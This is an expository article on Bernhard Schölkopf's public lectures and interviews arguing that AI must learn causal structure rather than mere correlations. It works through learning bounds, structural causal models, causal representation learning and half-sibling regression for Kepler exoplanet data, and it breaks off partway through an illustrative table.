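# Bernhard Schölkopf's public lectures and interviews on causality and the future of AI

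## Who is Bernhard Schölkopf, and where has he put his case to the public?

Bernhard Schölkopf (born 1968) is a German computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data. He became known in the 1990s for kernel methods, a family of techniques for finding patterns. Since about 2005 he has worked on causality, asking how a machine could learn what causes an event as well as what usually accompanies it. He heads the Empirical Inference department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. He is also a professor at ETH Zurich and scientific director of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, according to the BBVA Foundation. He founded that institute in 2023, after helping to start ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories. In November 2026 the order Pour le Mérite, a German society of eminent scholars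 and artists, elected him a member, according to SWP's *Tübinger Informatiker ausgezeichnet*.

Since 2011 he has also argued in public that AI will have to learn causes as well as correlations. He made the argument first to fellow specialists and later to mathematicians, audiences at prize events, magazine readers and podcast listeners.

### From physics to kernel methods

Schölkopf grew up in a village south of Stuttgart and bought a telescope at about twelve. He studied physics, mathematics and philosophy in Tübingen and London. In Times Higher Education's *Interview with Bernhard Schölkopf* (2019), he explained that he left physics because he had expected it to teach him what keeps the world together, but quantum mechanics turned his attention to the role of the observer. How an observer finds structure in the world became a research question for him, and he still described his work that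 way in 2019. He gave a more practical reason in Causal Bandits Podcast's *From Physics to Causal AI & Back* (2024), saying that quantum field theory was a beautiful subject but many smart people had already been thinking about it for fifty years.

Schölkopf came to machine learning through Bell Labs, an American industrial laboratory that took part in a student exchange programme. He came across Vladimir Vapnik in a description of its researchers. Vapnik, a mathematician from the Soviet Union, had written a book on the conditions under which one can identify dependencies in data. When Schölkopf arrived, Vapnik was writing another, *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, and Schölkopf proofread many drafts. He said on the podcast that it may be the scientific book that influenced him most. Vapnik supervised his doctorate, which he received from the Technical University of Berlin in 1997.

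They worked on learning from examples. Körber-Stiftung's *The Computing Tricks of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a brochure for the Körber Prize that Schölkopf won that year, explains this with apples and pears. A trainer shows pictures of the fruit to a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. The network guesses, the trainer marks the guess right or wrong, and the connections change a little. After many thousands of rounds, the network can sort new photographs, even though nobody has written down what defines a pear.

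A support vector machine does this kind of sorting with geometry. Suppose each person is a point on a chart of height against weight, and the task is to separate men from women. The machine computes a straight line with the men on one side and the women on the other, but short, light men and tall, heavy women can make this impossible. Kernel methods address this by lifting the points into three dimensions or many more, where a flat surface can divide the two groups. The lift has to be curved, which squares and products of the two measurements can achieve. A doctoral candidate in Schölkopf's group suggests in the brochure that one could raise each point by a third of the weight plus four times the height, but this only tilts the page, so points that no line could separate before stay inseparable.

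What makes the method cheap is a shortcut. Write φ(x) for the lifted version of a point x. The machine never needs φ(x) itself. It needs only the scalar product of pairs of lifted points, a single number that reflects their lengths and the angle between them, and a kernel function k computes that number from the original points:

k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩

For points with two coordinates, multiplying out the square shows that the function k(x, x′) = (x₁x′₁ + x₂x′₂)² equals the scalar product of the lifted points φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) and φ(x′). The computer only has to square the scalar product of the original points, without computing the three lifted coordinates. The same trick works when the lifted space has infinitely many dimensions.

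When Schölkopf shared a BBVA Foundation award with Vapnik and Isabelle Guyon, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems credited them with creating the support vector machine and him with extending its range and helping to found the wider field of kernel methods. In the 1990s such systems read handwritten digits almost as well as people did. According to the Max Planck Society's *Körber Prize 2019 for Bernhard Schölkopf* (2019), he became a Max Planck director in 2001 and in 2011 a founding director of the Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he still works.

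### The turn to causality

By his own account, Schölkopf came to causality through a lecture and a stubborn student. Around 2000, he went to a conference on the border between statistics and computer science to talk about kernels. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who had built a mathematical theory of cause and effect, also spoke there. Schölkopf told the podcast that he was "quite blown away" to learn that such a theory existed, but he was enjoying his own field too much to change direction.

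Some years later Dominik Janzing, a friend from his physics days who worked on quantum information, mentioned a student who wanted to write about causality. Janzing had told the student that causality was not really his subject, but the student persisted, and the two friends agreed to supervise the work together. Kernel methods gradually became a small part of Schölkopf's work. He says he soon stopped seeing causality as a separate subject, because many open problems in machine learning seemed to him connected with it. In 2017 he published a textbook, *Elements of Causal Inference*, with Janzing and Jonas Peters. In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) credits Pearl and his own collaborators with shaping his understanding. He describes the essay as largely a written-out version of his talks, which makes it the closest written record of what he was telling audiences in those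 years.

### The basic ideas

Two things correlate when knowing one helps to predict the other. In the Körber brochure, Schölkopf uses the example of a cow to show how correlation differs from causation. A neural network recognises cows in most photographs but has trouble when the cow stands on a beach, because the training pictures mostly showed cows on meadows. Grass predicts cows very well in those pictures, but it does not make an animal a cow, so a network that relies on grass goes wrong when the scenery changes.

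Many correlations come from a confounder, a common cause of two variables that don't affect each other. For example, umbrella sales and traffic jams rise on the same days because rain increases both, so banning umbrellas would not reduce traffic jams.

An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of only observing it, as when someone flips switches to find the one for the porch light. In *Don't chase after the Americans*, an interview that the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, published in 2023, Schölkopf describes this as wiggling one variable to see how another changes. When the interviewer asked about detecting cause and effect in data, he answered, "It's impossible with data alone." He and his colleagues have inferred the direction of cause from observations, but they did so by adding assumptions about the equations and the noise. He qualified his answer a moment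 later, saying that it is sometimes enough for conditions to change by themselves, and that his team had used this to find planets around other stars in data from the Kepler space telescope.

The i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption is that all data, past and future, come independently from one unchanging distribution, as repeated rolls of the same die do. Schölkopf points out in the podcast that apples in daylight violate this assumption, because the light an apple reflects in the morning has a very different spectrum from the light it reflects at midday. A system that had learned to judge ripeness only from midday pictures would have trouble with morning ones. Such a change between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. People barely notice the change in daylight because human vision corrects for the colour of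 the light.

Schölkopf concedes that correlations are enough for a learner while the i.i.d. assumption holds, so his case for causality depends on how often and how badly real data violate that assumption.

### The public record

Until 2018 Schölkopf made his case mainly to technical audiences. In *From kernels to causal inference* (Schölkopf, 2011), his Posner Lecture at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, he promised only "some initial thoughts" on what machine learning might gain from causal methods. He was more definite in *Toward Causal Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2015), a talk he gave to computer scientists at Cambridge and repeated two weeks later as a free lecture at Microsoft Research. He then gave keynotes at two more machine-learning conferences, ICML in 2017 and ICLR in 2018, the second titled *Learning Causal Mechanisms*. He also gave a plenary, *Statistical to Causal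 AI* (Schölkopf, 2021), at ICASSP, a conference for signal-processing engineers.

The Körber Prize widened Schölkopf's audience. The foundation raised the award to one million euros in 2019 and asked future winners to spend five per cent of it on science communication. It also invited journalists to a lecture in Hamburg on the eve of the ceremony (Körber-Stiftung, *Presentation of the Körber Prize 2019*, 2019). The next summer, Heidelberg University released a recorded lecture by Schölkopf, part of a series for "both the academic and general public" (Hector Fellow Academy, *Schölkopf to give Marsilius Lecture*, 2020). He later joined panels on AI in research and on Europe's economy. Falling Walls' *The Implications of AI for Science* lists him among the speakers on the first topic. Tech Europe's *Bernhard Schölkopf* lists him on a June 2026 panel on the second, with the politician Cem Özdemir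 and people from the shipping company Hapag-Lloyd and the consultancy Horváth.

| Date | Title or subject | Occasion | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | "From kernels to causal inference" | Posner Lecture, NeurIPS | Machine-learning researchers |
| 29 April and 15 May 2015 | "Toward Causal Machine Learning" | University of Cambridge; Microsoft Research Cambridge | Computer scientists; anyone who registered |
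| 2017 | "Causal Learning" | Keynote, ICML | Machine-learning researchers |
| 2018 | "Learning Causal Mechanisms" | Invited talk, ICLR | Machine-learning researchers |
| 12 September 2019 | "Organizing principles underlying artificial intelligence" | Körber Lecture, University of Hamburg | University audience and press |
| 17 October 2019 | Career, research, hype about AI | Interview, Times Higher Education | Readers in higher education |
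| 16 July 2020 | "Symbolische, Statistische und Kausale Intelligenz" (symbolic, statistical and causal intelligence) | Marsilius Lecture, Heidelberg University | Academic and general public |
| June 2021 | "Statistical to Causal AI" | Plenary, ICASSP | Signal-processing engineers |
| September 2021 | Opportunities and risks of AI | BBVA Foundation award ceremony, Bilbao (award announced 2020) | Ceremony guests and press |
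| 2021 | Conversation | Amazon Science | Readers of Amazon's research site |
| 11 July 2022 | "From statistical to causal learning" | Invited section lecture, International Congress of Mathematicians | Mathematicians |
| 2023 | "Don't chase after the Americans"; the development and success of machine learning | Interview and Christmas Lecture, Leopoldina | General public |
| 2023 | "The Implications of AI for Science: Friend or Foe?" | Panel, Falling Walls | Scientists and their funders |
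| 2024 | "From Physics to Causal AI & Back" | Causal Bandits Podcast | Researchers and practitioners in causality |
| 1 June 2026 | "Building Europe's AI-Powered Innovation Economy" | Panel, Tech Europe | Business and politics |

Schölkopf's lecture at the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM) was an invited section lecture rather than a plenary. The congress meets every four years, with a small number of plenary lecturers and a larger number invited to speak within a subject section. IMS's *Plenary and invited speakers at International Congress of Mathematicians 2022* (2021) lists Schölkopf among the invited lecturers of Section 17, Statistics and Data Analysis, alongside the AI researchers Yann LeCun and David Silver. The sectional schedule of the ICM (2022) places his lecture on Monday 11 July, in virtual Room 12. The written version, *From statistical to causal learning*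 by Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), fills 54 pages of the seventh volume of the proceedings.

A section lecture is still a considerable honour among mathematicians. The organisers had planned the congress for St Petersburg but moved it online. Schölkopf gave his 45-minute talk in person in a Bonn lecture hall, as the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics' *Virtual ICM 2022* (2022) had announced, with a short discussion afterwards for those in the room.

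### From prediction to intelligent behaviour

Much of what he says in public has stayed the same for years. In the Körber brochure he quotes Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, as saying that thinking is "nothing but acting in an imagined space", and he repeats the line in the podcast five years later. The abstracts of his talks are more revealing, because he reused the text and changed only parts of it.

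Schölkopf's 2015 and 2021 abstracts open with the same two sentences. He says that machine learning finds dependences in data in order to predict, and that one can also try to go beyond statistics to the underlying causal structures. He then asks whether causal knowledge can "help prediction in machine learning tasks" (2015) or "help us produce intelligent behavior" (2021). Both times he answers yes and gives the same reason in the same words, that causal models are "more robust to changes that occur in real world datasets". His 2018 ICLR abstract still has the older question, so he rewrote it between 2018 and 2021. The titles of his Körber and Marsilius lectures, which introduce "artificial intelligence" and then "intelligence", suggest he did so in 2019 or 2020.

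The change of audience may explain some of this, since a prize lecture calls for a bigger theme than a departmental seminar. Even so, he now draws a much larger conclusion from the same premise. If a model holds up when the data change, that is a good reason to expect better predictions from it, but a weaker reason to expect intelligent behaviour, which also involves choosing what to do. The line from Lorenz could support the larger conclusion, because a system that thinks by acting in imagination needs some representation of what its actions would cause. Schölkopf uses that line in his interviews but leaves it out of the abstract.

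In 2015 Schölkopf described causal knowledge as helpful for prediction, and in 2021 as something that could play "a central role." He went further at the mathematicians' congress in 2022, where he and von Kügelgen wrote that progress on some of the hard open problems of AI "may require" a better understanding of causality. Although "may" is cautious, this is a riskier claim than saying that such understanding helps, because a machine that solved those problems without it would count against the claim that it is required but not the claim that it helps.

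## Why does he say that learning from correlations is not enough?

Schölkopf's claim that AI's hard problems "may require" an understanding of causality rests on an argument about when learning from correlations is guaranteed to work. In the written version of the congress lecture, he and his Tübingen colleague Julius von Kügelgen first explain what a machine can reliably learn from correlations, and then examine when that learning stops being reliable.

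### Rules, statistics, causes

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen begin with a history in three stages. In the 1950s, scientists understood that computers can process symbols as well as numbers, and many expected symbols and rules written by people to be enough to produce intelligence. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen call this the symbol-rule hypothesis. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1956 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Early programs made progress on proofs and chess, but things that most animals do easily turned out to be very hard. Even in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the computer could not recognise or move a chess piece, so a person sat at the board and moved the pieces for it.

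The second stage, machine learning, was inspired by animals, which learn both their concepts and their rules from experience. In 1958, newspapers reported on Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a machine that learned from examples. The third stage, causal modelling, adds a description of what happens when someone intervenes in a system.

The real history is less orderly. The perceptron is about as old as the first symbolic programs, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen acknowledge that research on causality in computer science developed alongside symbolic AI. As in symbolic AI, a person normally has to choose the variables in a causal model. Schölkopf's current programme, causal representation learning, is an attempt to remove that step.

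### What statistical learning guarantees

Leibniz noticed that if you shake ink onto a sheet of paper, you can always find an equation that passes through all the spots. An equation that fits the data is therefore evidence of a law only if it is simple. Statistical learning theory formalizes this idea.

Suppose a program has to sort inputs x into two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. It receives m examples, drawn independently from one unknown distribution p(x, y), and chooses a function f that assigns a class to every possible input. The expected risk is the average error of f over everything that p could produce:

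R[f] = ∫ c(y, f(x)) dp(x, y)

The loss c(y, f(x)) = ½|f(x) − y| equals 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so R[f] is the probability that f misclassifies a new example. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows p. What the program can compute is the empirical risk, the share of its m training examples that f gets wrong:

R_emp[f] = (1/m) Σᵢ c(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

How far apart these two numbers can be depends on how flexible the available functions are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension h, the largest number of points that the functions can split into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three suitably placed points on a page but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3. Flat surfaces in a space of d measurements have a VC dimension of d + 1.

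The bound in the lecture holds for all functions in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

R[f] ≤ R_emp[f] + √( (h(log(2m/h) + 1) + log(4/δ)) / m )

Here δ is the accepted chance of having drawn a misleading sample, and log is the natural logarithm. With m = 10,000 examples, h = 10 and δ = 0.05, the term with h is about 86.0 and log(4/δ) is about 4.4. Their sum divided by 10,000 is about 0.00904, and its square root is about 0.095. So if f misclassifies 2 per cent of the training examples, we can be 95 per cent confident that it will misclassify at most about 11.5 per cent of new ones.

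With h = 5,000 and the same data, the square root is larger than 1. The bound is then useless, because no error rate can exceed 1. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of learning people's telephone numbers from their names. Only a very flexible class of functions could fit the training data, and the fit would not help predict the next person's number. They say that the theory only partly explains the success of modern neural networks, which are also very flexible.

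### The cow on the beach

The bound covers only new examples from the same distribution p as the training examples, so it needs the i.i.d. assumption. Schölkopf's cow example shows what happens when that assumption fails.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier has learned only that grass means cow. In its training photographs, 98 per cent of the cows stand on grass, and 2 per cent of the pictures without a cow show grass. The classifier is therefore wrong 2 per cent of the time, and it will do about as well on new photographs from the same source. On a beach with no grass, it misses every cow. The theorem still holds for p, but the beach photographs come from another distribution, so more photographs of meadows would tighten the bound without making it apply to beaches.

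When data violate the i.i.d. assumption, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write, "all bets are off." The violation can be tiny. Carefully chosen noise that no human eye would notice can make a vision system confuse traffic signs. The phrase fairly describes what the theory can guarantee, but in practice a system may still do well on shifted data, and an engineer can add beach photographs to the training set so that p includes beaches. That remedy works for changes that are foreseen or that a very broad dataset includes. It would not help with the lecture's next example, in which the data are perfect and the learner still lacks the answer.

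### Two genes

A biologist measures the activity of two genes, A and B, and finds that both have the same strong correlation with a trait Y of the organism. The biologist now wants to predict the effect of a knock-out experiment, which sets a gene's activity to zero. Knocking out gene A changes the trait because A affects it directly, but knocking out gene B does not change it because B and the trait only share a common cause.

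Schölkopf shows this in the lecture with clouds of points. The numbers below are a noise-free illustration in which A and the hidden cause C vary in exactly the same way around an average of 5.

| | Gene A | Gene B |
|---|---|---|
| How the trait arises | Y = 2A | B = C and Y = 2C, with C hidden |
| What an observer records | Y is always twice A and averages 10 | Y is always twice B and averages 10 |
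| Average Y after a knock-out | 0 | 10 |

A learner that sees only the measurements finds the rule "double the gene's activity" in both cases, and the rule makes no errors on them. For a knock-out the rule predicts 0, which is right for gene A and wrong by 10 on average for gene B. More measurements would not help, because both cases produce the same data. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen add that both genes remain good predictors as long as nobody interferes, so the example is not an argument against using correlations to forecast.

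### What a causal model adds

A structural causal model contains one equation for each variable:

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

PA_i stands for the parents of X_i, which are its direct causes in the model. U_i is a noise term for everything the model leaves unexplained, and f_i is the mechanism that computes X_i from PA_i and U_i. The sign := marks a direction, so Y := 2A means that the trait gets its value from the gene and, unlike the ordinary equation Y = 2A, can't be rearranged as A = Y/2. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen usually assume that no variable causes itself, even indirectly, and that the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out hidden confounders.

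An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. The model for gene B has three equations, C := U_C, B := C and Y := 2C. A knock-out changes the second to B := 0. The equation for Y doesn't contain B, so Y still averages 10. For gene A the equations are A := U_A and Y := 2A, and replacing the first with A := 0 gives Y = 0. Both models fit everything the observer recorded, but they predict different results for the experiment.

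Schölkopf, in *Causality*, a set of course slides, has a more personal example. One can ask how likely a participant in his course is to get a paper into NeurIPS, or how likely anyone would be to do so after being made to take the course. Write x for taking the course, y for an accepted paper and z for being a strong student. The two probabilities are:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(z) p(y | x, z)

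The first uses the share of strong students among those who chose the course, and the second uses their share among all students. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all students are strong, that 80 per cent of participants are, and that the course has no effect. Strong students succeed 30 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent. Participants then succeed 25 per cent of the time, but a student picked at random and sent to the course would succeed only 17.5 per cent of the time. Someone who had measured strength could work out the 17.5 per cent from observations, without forcing anybody to attend, but only by relying on the causal assumption that strength is the only confounder.

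Structural models can also answer questions about what would have happened. In one of the lecture's examples, Y := 3X + U_Y, and someone has observed X = 2 and Y = 6.5. The noise, U_Y, must have been 0.5, so if X had been 1 in that same case, Y would have been 3.5. If X is set to 1 in a new case, the noise is unknown and Y would average 3. Pearl calls these three kinds of question the ladder of causation: what we see, what happens if we act, and what would have happened otherwise.

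### Why mechanisms might survive a move

A causal model that held in only one place would be little better than a correlation. Schölkopf's reason for expecting more is the assumption of independent mechanisms, and the lecture explains it with weather stations. Higher places tend to be colder because altitude A affects temperature T. One can write the joint distribution of the two in either order:

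p(A, T) = p(A) p(T | A) = p(T) p(A | T)

Both are mathematically correct. Austria and Switzerland have stations at different heights, so p(A) differs between them. But the physics that makes mountain air cold is the same in both countries, so p(T | A) should be similar, and someone who has learned it in Austria can use it in Switzerland. The reverse rule p(A | T), used to guess altitude from temperature, depends on how many high stations a country has, so it differs between the two countries, as does p(T).

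Schölkopf and von Kügelgen assume that the mechanisms p(X_i | PA_i) neither influence nor carry information about one another. They also hypothesize that a small change in the world usually alters only a few mechanisms. If this is right, a learner that stores each mechanism separately can update the ones that changed and keep the rest. In the cow example, the model could update its representation of where cows stand without changing its representation of what they look like.

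This part of the argument is an assumption about how the world is built, which they present as a principle and a hypothesis. It also depends on having the right variables. Stations in northern Norway are colder than Austrian ones at the same height, so the Austrian rule would fail there unless the model also included latitude. A table in the lecture lists causal models as able to predict under distribution shift and intervention, where statistical models fail. But under whether the model can be learned from data, the table has "yes" for statistical models and a question mark for causal ones.

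### How causes can show up in data after all

Schölkopf told the Leopoldina that causes cannot be found from data alone. This holds for i.i.d. observations when nothing is assumed about how they were generated. The lecture's methods for discovering causes from observational data all use additional assumptions or information.

Some of them add an assumption about the form of the equations. Suppose Y := f(X) + V, where the noise V is independent of X and f is steep in some places and flat in others. Then the scatter of Y is the same at every value of X, but the scatter of X varies with the value of Y. Where f is steep, a value of Y narrows X to a small range, and where f is flat, many values of X would fit. So in general only the true direction gives independent noise, and that reveals which variable is the cause. This method fails if f is a straight line and both the cause and the noise follow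 bell curves. It would also fail for the two genes above, where there is no noise to examine. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen claim only that such methods find the direction "better than chance".

Other methods use naturally occurring changes. With data from both Austria and Switzerland, a learner can check which of the two rules stays the same in both countries. If p(T | A) stays the same and p(A | T) changes, that is evidence that altitude affects temperature. This requires no intervention, but it does require data from more than one distribution and the assumption that mechanisms change separately.

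### Does the argument apply to text?

The two-gene example is sound, and a general theorem supports it. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, state it as the Causal Hierarchy Theorem: without causal assumptions, the observational distribution of a system does not determine what interventions would do to it. More computing power does not change this. But the theorem applies to a learner that sees samples of the variables themselves, such as columns of altitudes and temperatures. A large language model learns from sentences, and many of them describe what happened when somebody did something.

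*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) states this objection best: "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." The results of an experiment are still experimental data when someone reads about them instead of running the experiment, and the internet contains many scientific articles and accounts of people debugging programs.

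Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn how to experiment by watching an expert. The agent studied recordings of an expert who set each of five variables in turn, saw what changed, and then chose the best way to raise one of them. Variable D never affected variable E in the recordings but was an important cause of E in the test. The agent discovered this through its own interventions and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than rules based on correlations did. However, the agent had to be able to intervene during the test, and the systems were small. The researchers also say that passive learning is not as good as active learning and that confounding remains a problem.

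Pearl, whose theory Schölkopf builds on, accepted much of the objection. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that the restrictions of the ladder no longer hold when "the data is text", because text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own. ChatGPT had eventually answered his firing-squad puzzle, but he expected it to need prompting from scratch for an inoculation problem with the same structure.

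*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) develops this point into a fuller reply. It agrees that text opens a "loop hole" in the theorem, and it also uses the example of altitude and temperature: one can infer the relation from measurements, or read on Wikipedia that high places are cold. The paper conjectures that language models do the second, reciting causal facts, including false ones, without the understanding that comes from working them out. Yet it also defines a model as causal with respect to a question if the model can answer with the right causal fact, wherever that fact came from. A model that only recites what it has read can meet that definition. The remaining dispute is whether such a model can handle a system that nobody has described to it.

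In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) tested this on a small scale. They described 59,049 structural causal models, each with four variables, in a simple invented language. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next symbol. For 1,000 of the causal models, the training data contained only noisy results of interventions and no answers to counterfactual questions. The network still answered such questions about them with an average error of 0.016, against 2.237 for a baseline that always guessed the average, so it could not have been reciting answers from its training data. When the researchers altered the network's internal record of one causal link, its answers changed to match the altered causal model. The experiment covered only simple linear models, but it refutes the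 claim that predicting the next symbol can never produce causal reasoning.

A model may not use records of interventions even when it has them. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, built artificial worlds in which a hidden confounder made X and Y correlate negatively although raising X raised Y. Small transformers had to predict the effect of setting X. With only the results of interventions in the prompt, the model got the direction right in 41 of 50 worlds. When half of the records were plain observations, a model trained on such mixtures got it right in 18 and reversed it in 19. Deleting the observations from the prompt restored most of the lost ability. These networks were far smaller than commercial ones, but they made the mistake Schölkopf warns about even though the prompt also contained better evidence from interventions.

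One version of the objection is close to Schölkopf's own position. Pietsch (2026) argues in *Words as Difference Makers* that language models learn causal structure by comparing a huge range of contexts and finding which differences matter, much as an experimenter varies one circumstance at a time. This resembles the comparison of Austria with Switzerland, where changing conditions take the place of an intervention. The weak point of this argument is that nobody varies the contexts on purpose. People choose what to write about, and their choices can be confounded, as the students' choice of course was.

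## What does he think machines need instead?

The gene and weather station examples in Schölkopf's congress lecture use variables that somebody had already chosen to measure, namely gene activity, altitude and temperature. A machine with a camera gets only pixels. Nobody tells it which pixels form a cup, or that someone could move the cup without touching the lamp above it. Causal representation learning is the attempt to learn such variables and the causal relations between them from raw data.

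Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues set out this problem in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021). In a conversation late that year, Schölkopf, then also a vice president at Amazon, described it as the next frontier in AI research, according to a paraphrase published a year later in the Amazon Science article *NeurIPS*. The words the article quotes from him are about reasoning, which he thought AI would need in order to get away from "this pure pattern recognition view of intelligence".

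### Finding the pieces

On the Causal Bandits Podcast in 2024, Schölkopf used chess to explain why it is hard for a machine to discover objects for itself. A conventional chess program receives the types and positions of the pieces and searches through the possible moves. A machine without that information would have to watch people play, and perhaps move things around itself, to discover that there are pieces at all. He thinks this may be harder than playing chess. Deep Blue had solved only the problem of playing, and it needed a person to move its pieces.

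The hints come from changes in the scene. If someone moves the cup, the pixels that shift together probably belong to one object. If the lamp dims, the whole picture darkens although nothing has moved, which suggests that lighting is a separate variable. Moving the camera gives further clues. All of these changes violate the i.i.d. assumption, so the distribution shifts that cause trouble for an ordinary learner provide information here.

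Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write the problem as X = g(S). X is the picture, with one number for every pixel. S is a short list of causal variables, such as the position of the cup and the brightness of the lamp, and a structural causal model connects them. The function g turns S into X. The learner has to recover S and the causal model from X. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen see "no hope" of doing this with i.i.d. pictures alone, because even the easier case, where the variables in S are independent of one another, generally has no unique solution.

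A small example shows why. Suppose the cup's position P and the lamp's brightness L vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two other quantities:

A = (P + L)/√2 and B = (P − L)/√2

A and B are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A machine could describe every picture as accurately with A and B as with P and L, and nobody could tell from the collection's statistics which pair someone could adjust. Then somebody turns the lamp up, so that L averages 1. P still averages 0, but A now averages about 0.71 and B about −0.71. The description using P and L has changed in one variable, while the one using A and B has changed in both. A learner that prefers descriptions in which fewer variables change will choose P and L. That preference rests on the lecture's hypothesis that small changes usually alter few mechanisms, and the learner will go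 wrong wherever the hypothesis is false.

Schölkopf's group has proved that part of S can be learned in some settings. One proof, listed in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Causal representation learning*, concerns self-supervised learning, in which a network learns without labels. The network is given two altered copies of a photograph, such as a crop and a blurred version, and learns to represent them alike. Under certain technical assumptions, it recovers what the copies share, which the researchers call content, and discards what the alterations change. This is encouraging because common training methods already work this way. But the guarantee covers the content only as a single block, not the cup and the table separately, and people have to choose the alterations.

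### Acting in an imagined space

Representing objects is of little use to a machine that can't also imagine moving them. In the podcast, Schölkopf considers what it would take for a machine to think as Konrad Lorenz described, by acting in an imagined space. The machine would have to represent its own actions in the same working space as the objects. His model is the brain, where the visual cortex holds representations that depend strongly on signals from outside. The brain also keeps efference copies, internal copies of the commands it sends to muscles, such as those that move the eyes. An animal that has both can begin to simulate what would happen if it acted.

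He takes a test for such simulations from the nineteenth-century physicist Heinrich Hertz. Imagining a move and reading off the result should give the same answer as making the move and then looking. Write s for the state of the world, R for looking at it, a for a real action and ã for the imagined version of that action. The condition is:

R(a(s)) = ã(R(s))

Suppose a cup stands 30 centimetres from the left edge of a table that is 60 centimetres wide. R records the distance, 30. The imagined action "push it 20 centimetres to the right" adds 20 and gives 50. If someone really pushes the cup that far and then measures the distance, it is also 50, so the imagined result matches the real one.

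Now suppose that R records only whether the cup is on the table. Cups at 30 and 50 centimetres then get the same record. A real push leaves the first cup on the table and sends the second over the edge, but the imagined push must give the same result for both because it starts from the same record, so it is wrong for one of them. This representation is too coarse for pushing cups, although it would be enough for counting them. The condition is not sufficient by itself, because a representation that gives every state of the world the same record satisfies it trivially. R must also keep whatever information the task requires.

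Schölkopf says a world model lets an animal "learn without having to risk your life every time". Someone who falls ill after a meal can think back to what was different about it. A hunter can work out how the angle and force of a throw affect a spear's flight. But simulation takes a lot of computation, and he doubts that people use it for everything. After thousands of throws, the hunter no longer needs the model, except perhaps to teach a child. Schölkopf sees no clear line between acting from a model and acting from habit, so his claim is more modest than the quotation from Lorenz suggests.

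### The argument from limited resources

Schölkopf thinks limited resources help explain why a learner would develop causal variables that nobody built in. An animal has little training data, a limited brain and limited energy, yet it has to manage many tasks in changing conditions, so it benefits from learning a skill once and reusing it. For example, human vision's correction for changing daylight works for apples, pears and faces alike.

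Schölkopf adds that if the world also consists of separate mechanisms, the modules that an economical learner keeps may come to correspond to them. For example, the eye's gain control, which adjusts its sensitivity as brightness changes, has nothing physically in common with the sun or the clouds, but its role in vision matches their role in producing the scene. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen say that in this sense it represents them.

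The early steps have good support. Animals work with limited resources, colour constancy exists, and, as Schölkopf mentions in the lecture, evolution has put some brain regions to new uses. He then assumes that the world is made of separable mechanisms, and conjectures that scarcity therefore leads a learner to modules that mirror them. He introduced this conjecture in the podcast as a "fascinating thought". His host, Alex Molak, brought up simulations by Donald Hoffman in which agents that perceived their surroundings accurately died out, while agents with a useful bias survived. Schölkopf agreed that this might explain something about human thinking, but he turned to the resources that simulation requires without saying how Hoffman's results affected his conjecture.

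The conjecture can hold despite some bias, since a module can have the right role without giving an accurate picture. A harder problem is that shortcuts also need few resources. The rule "grass means cow" takes up little room in a brain, and a learner would give it up only after meeting cows elsewhere, so varied environments seem to matter at least as much as scarce resources. The argument is also weaker for large AI companies. Schölkopf says that modern AI is not forced to be clever about modules, because "we just make the system bigger and bigger". He and von Kügelgen expect the pressure to return when learning systems have to fit into small, battery-powered devices.

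### Planets behind the telescope's errors

Schölkopf's favourite application is the search for planets around other stars. NASA's Kepler space telescope, launched in 2009, monitored 150,000 stars for transits, the slight dimming when a planet passes in front of its star. The telescope's errors were often far larger than the dimming. His team noticed that stars light years apart showed similar noise. Since such stars can't influence each other, the telescope had to be the common cause.

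In *Removing systematic errors for exoplanet search via latent causes*, Schölkopf, Hogg and colleagues (2015) turned this observation into a method. Let Q be the star's own signal, including any transit, and N the state of the telescope. The measured brightness is Y = Q + f(N), where f is unknown. X stands for measurements of other stars, which share the telescope's errors but contain no information about Q. Whatever X can predict about the changes in Y must therefore come from the telescope, so one subtracts the prediction:

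Q̂ = Y − E[Y | X]

If the other stars determine f(N) completely, then E[Y | X] = E[Q] + f(N), and the subtraction leaves Q − E[Q], the star's signal shifted by a constant. The researchers call the method half-sibling regression because X and Y share one parent, the telescope.

This invented example has one comparison star, and all values are deviations from normal brightness in parts per million. The telescope's errors affect the target star twice as strongly as the comparison star, and a planet dims the target by 60 in exposures 3 and 6.

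| Exposure | Comparison star X | Target star Y | Average Y for that X | Estimate Q̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +100 | +200 | +180 | +20 |
| 2 | −100 | −200 | −220 | +20 |
| 3 | +100 | +140 | +180 | −40 |
| 4 | +100 | +200 | +180 | +20 |
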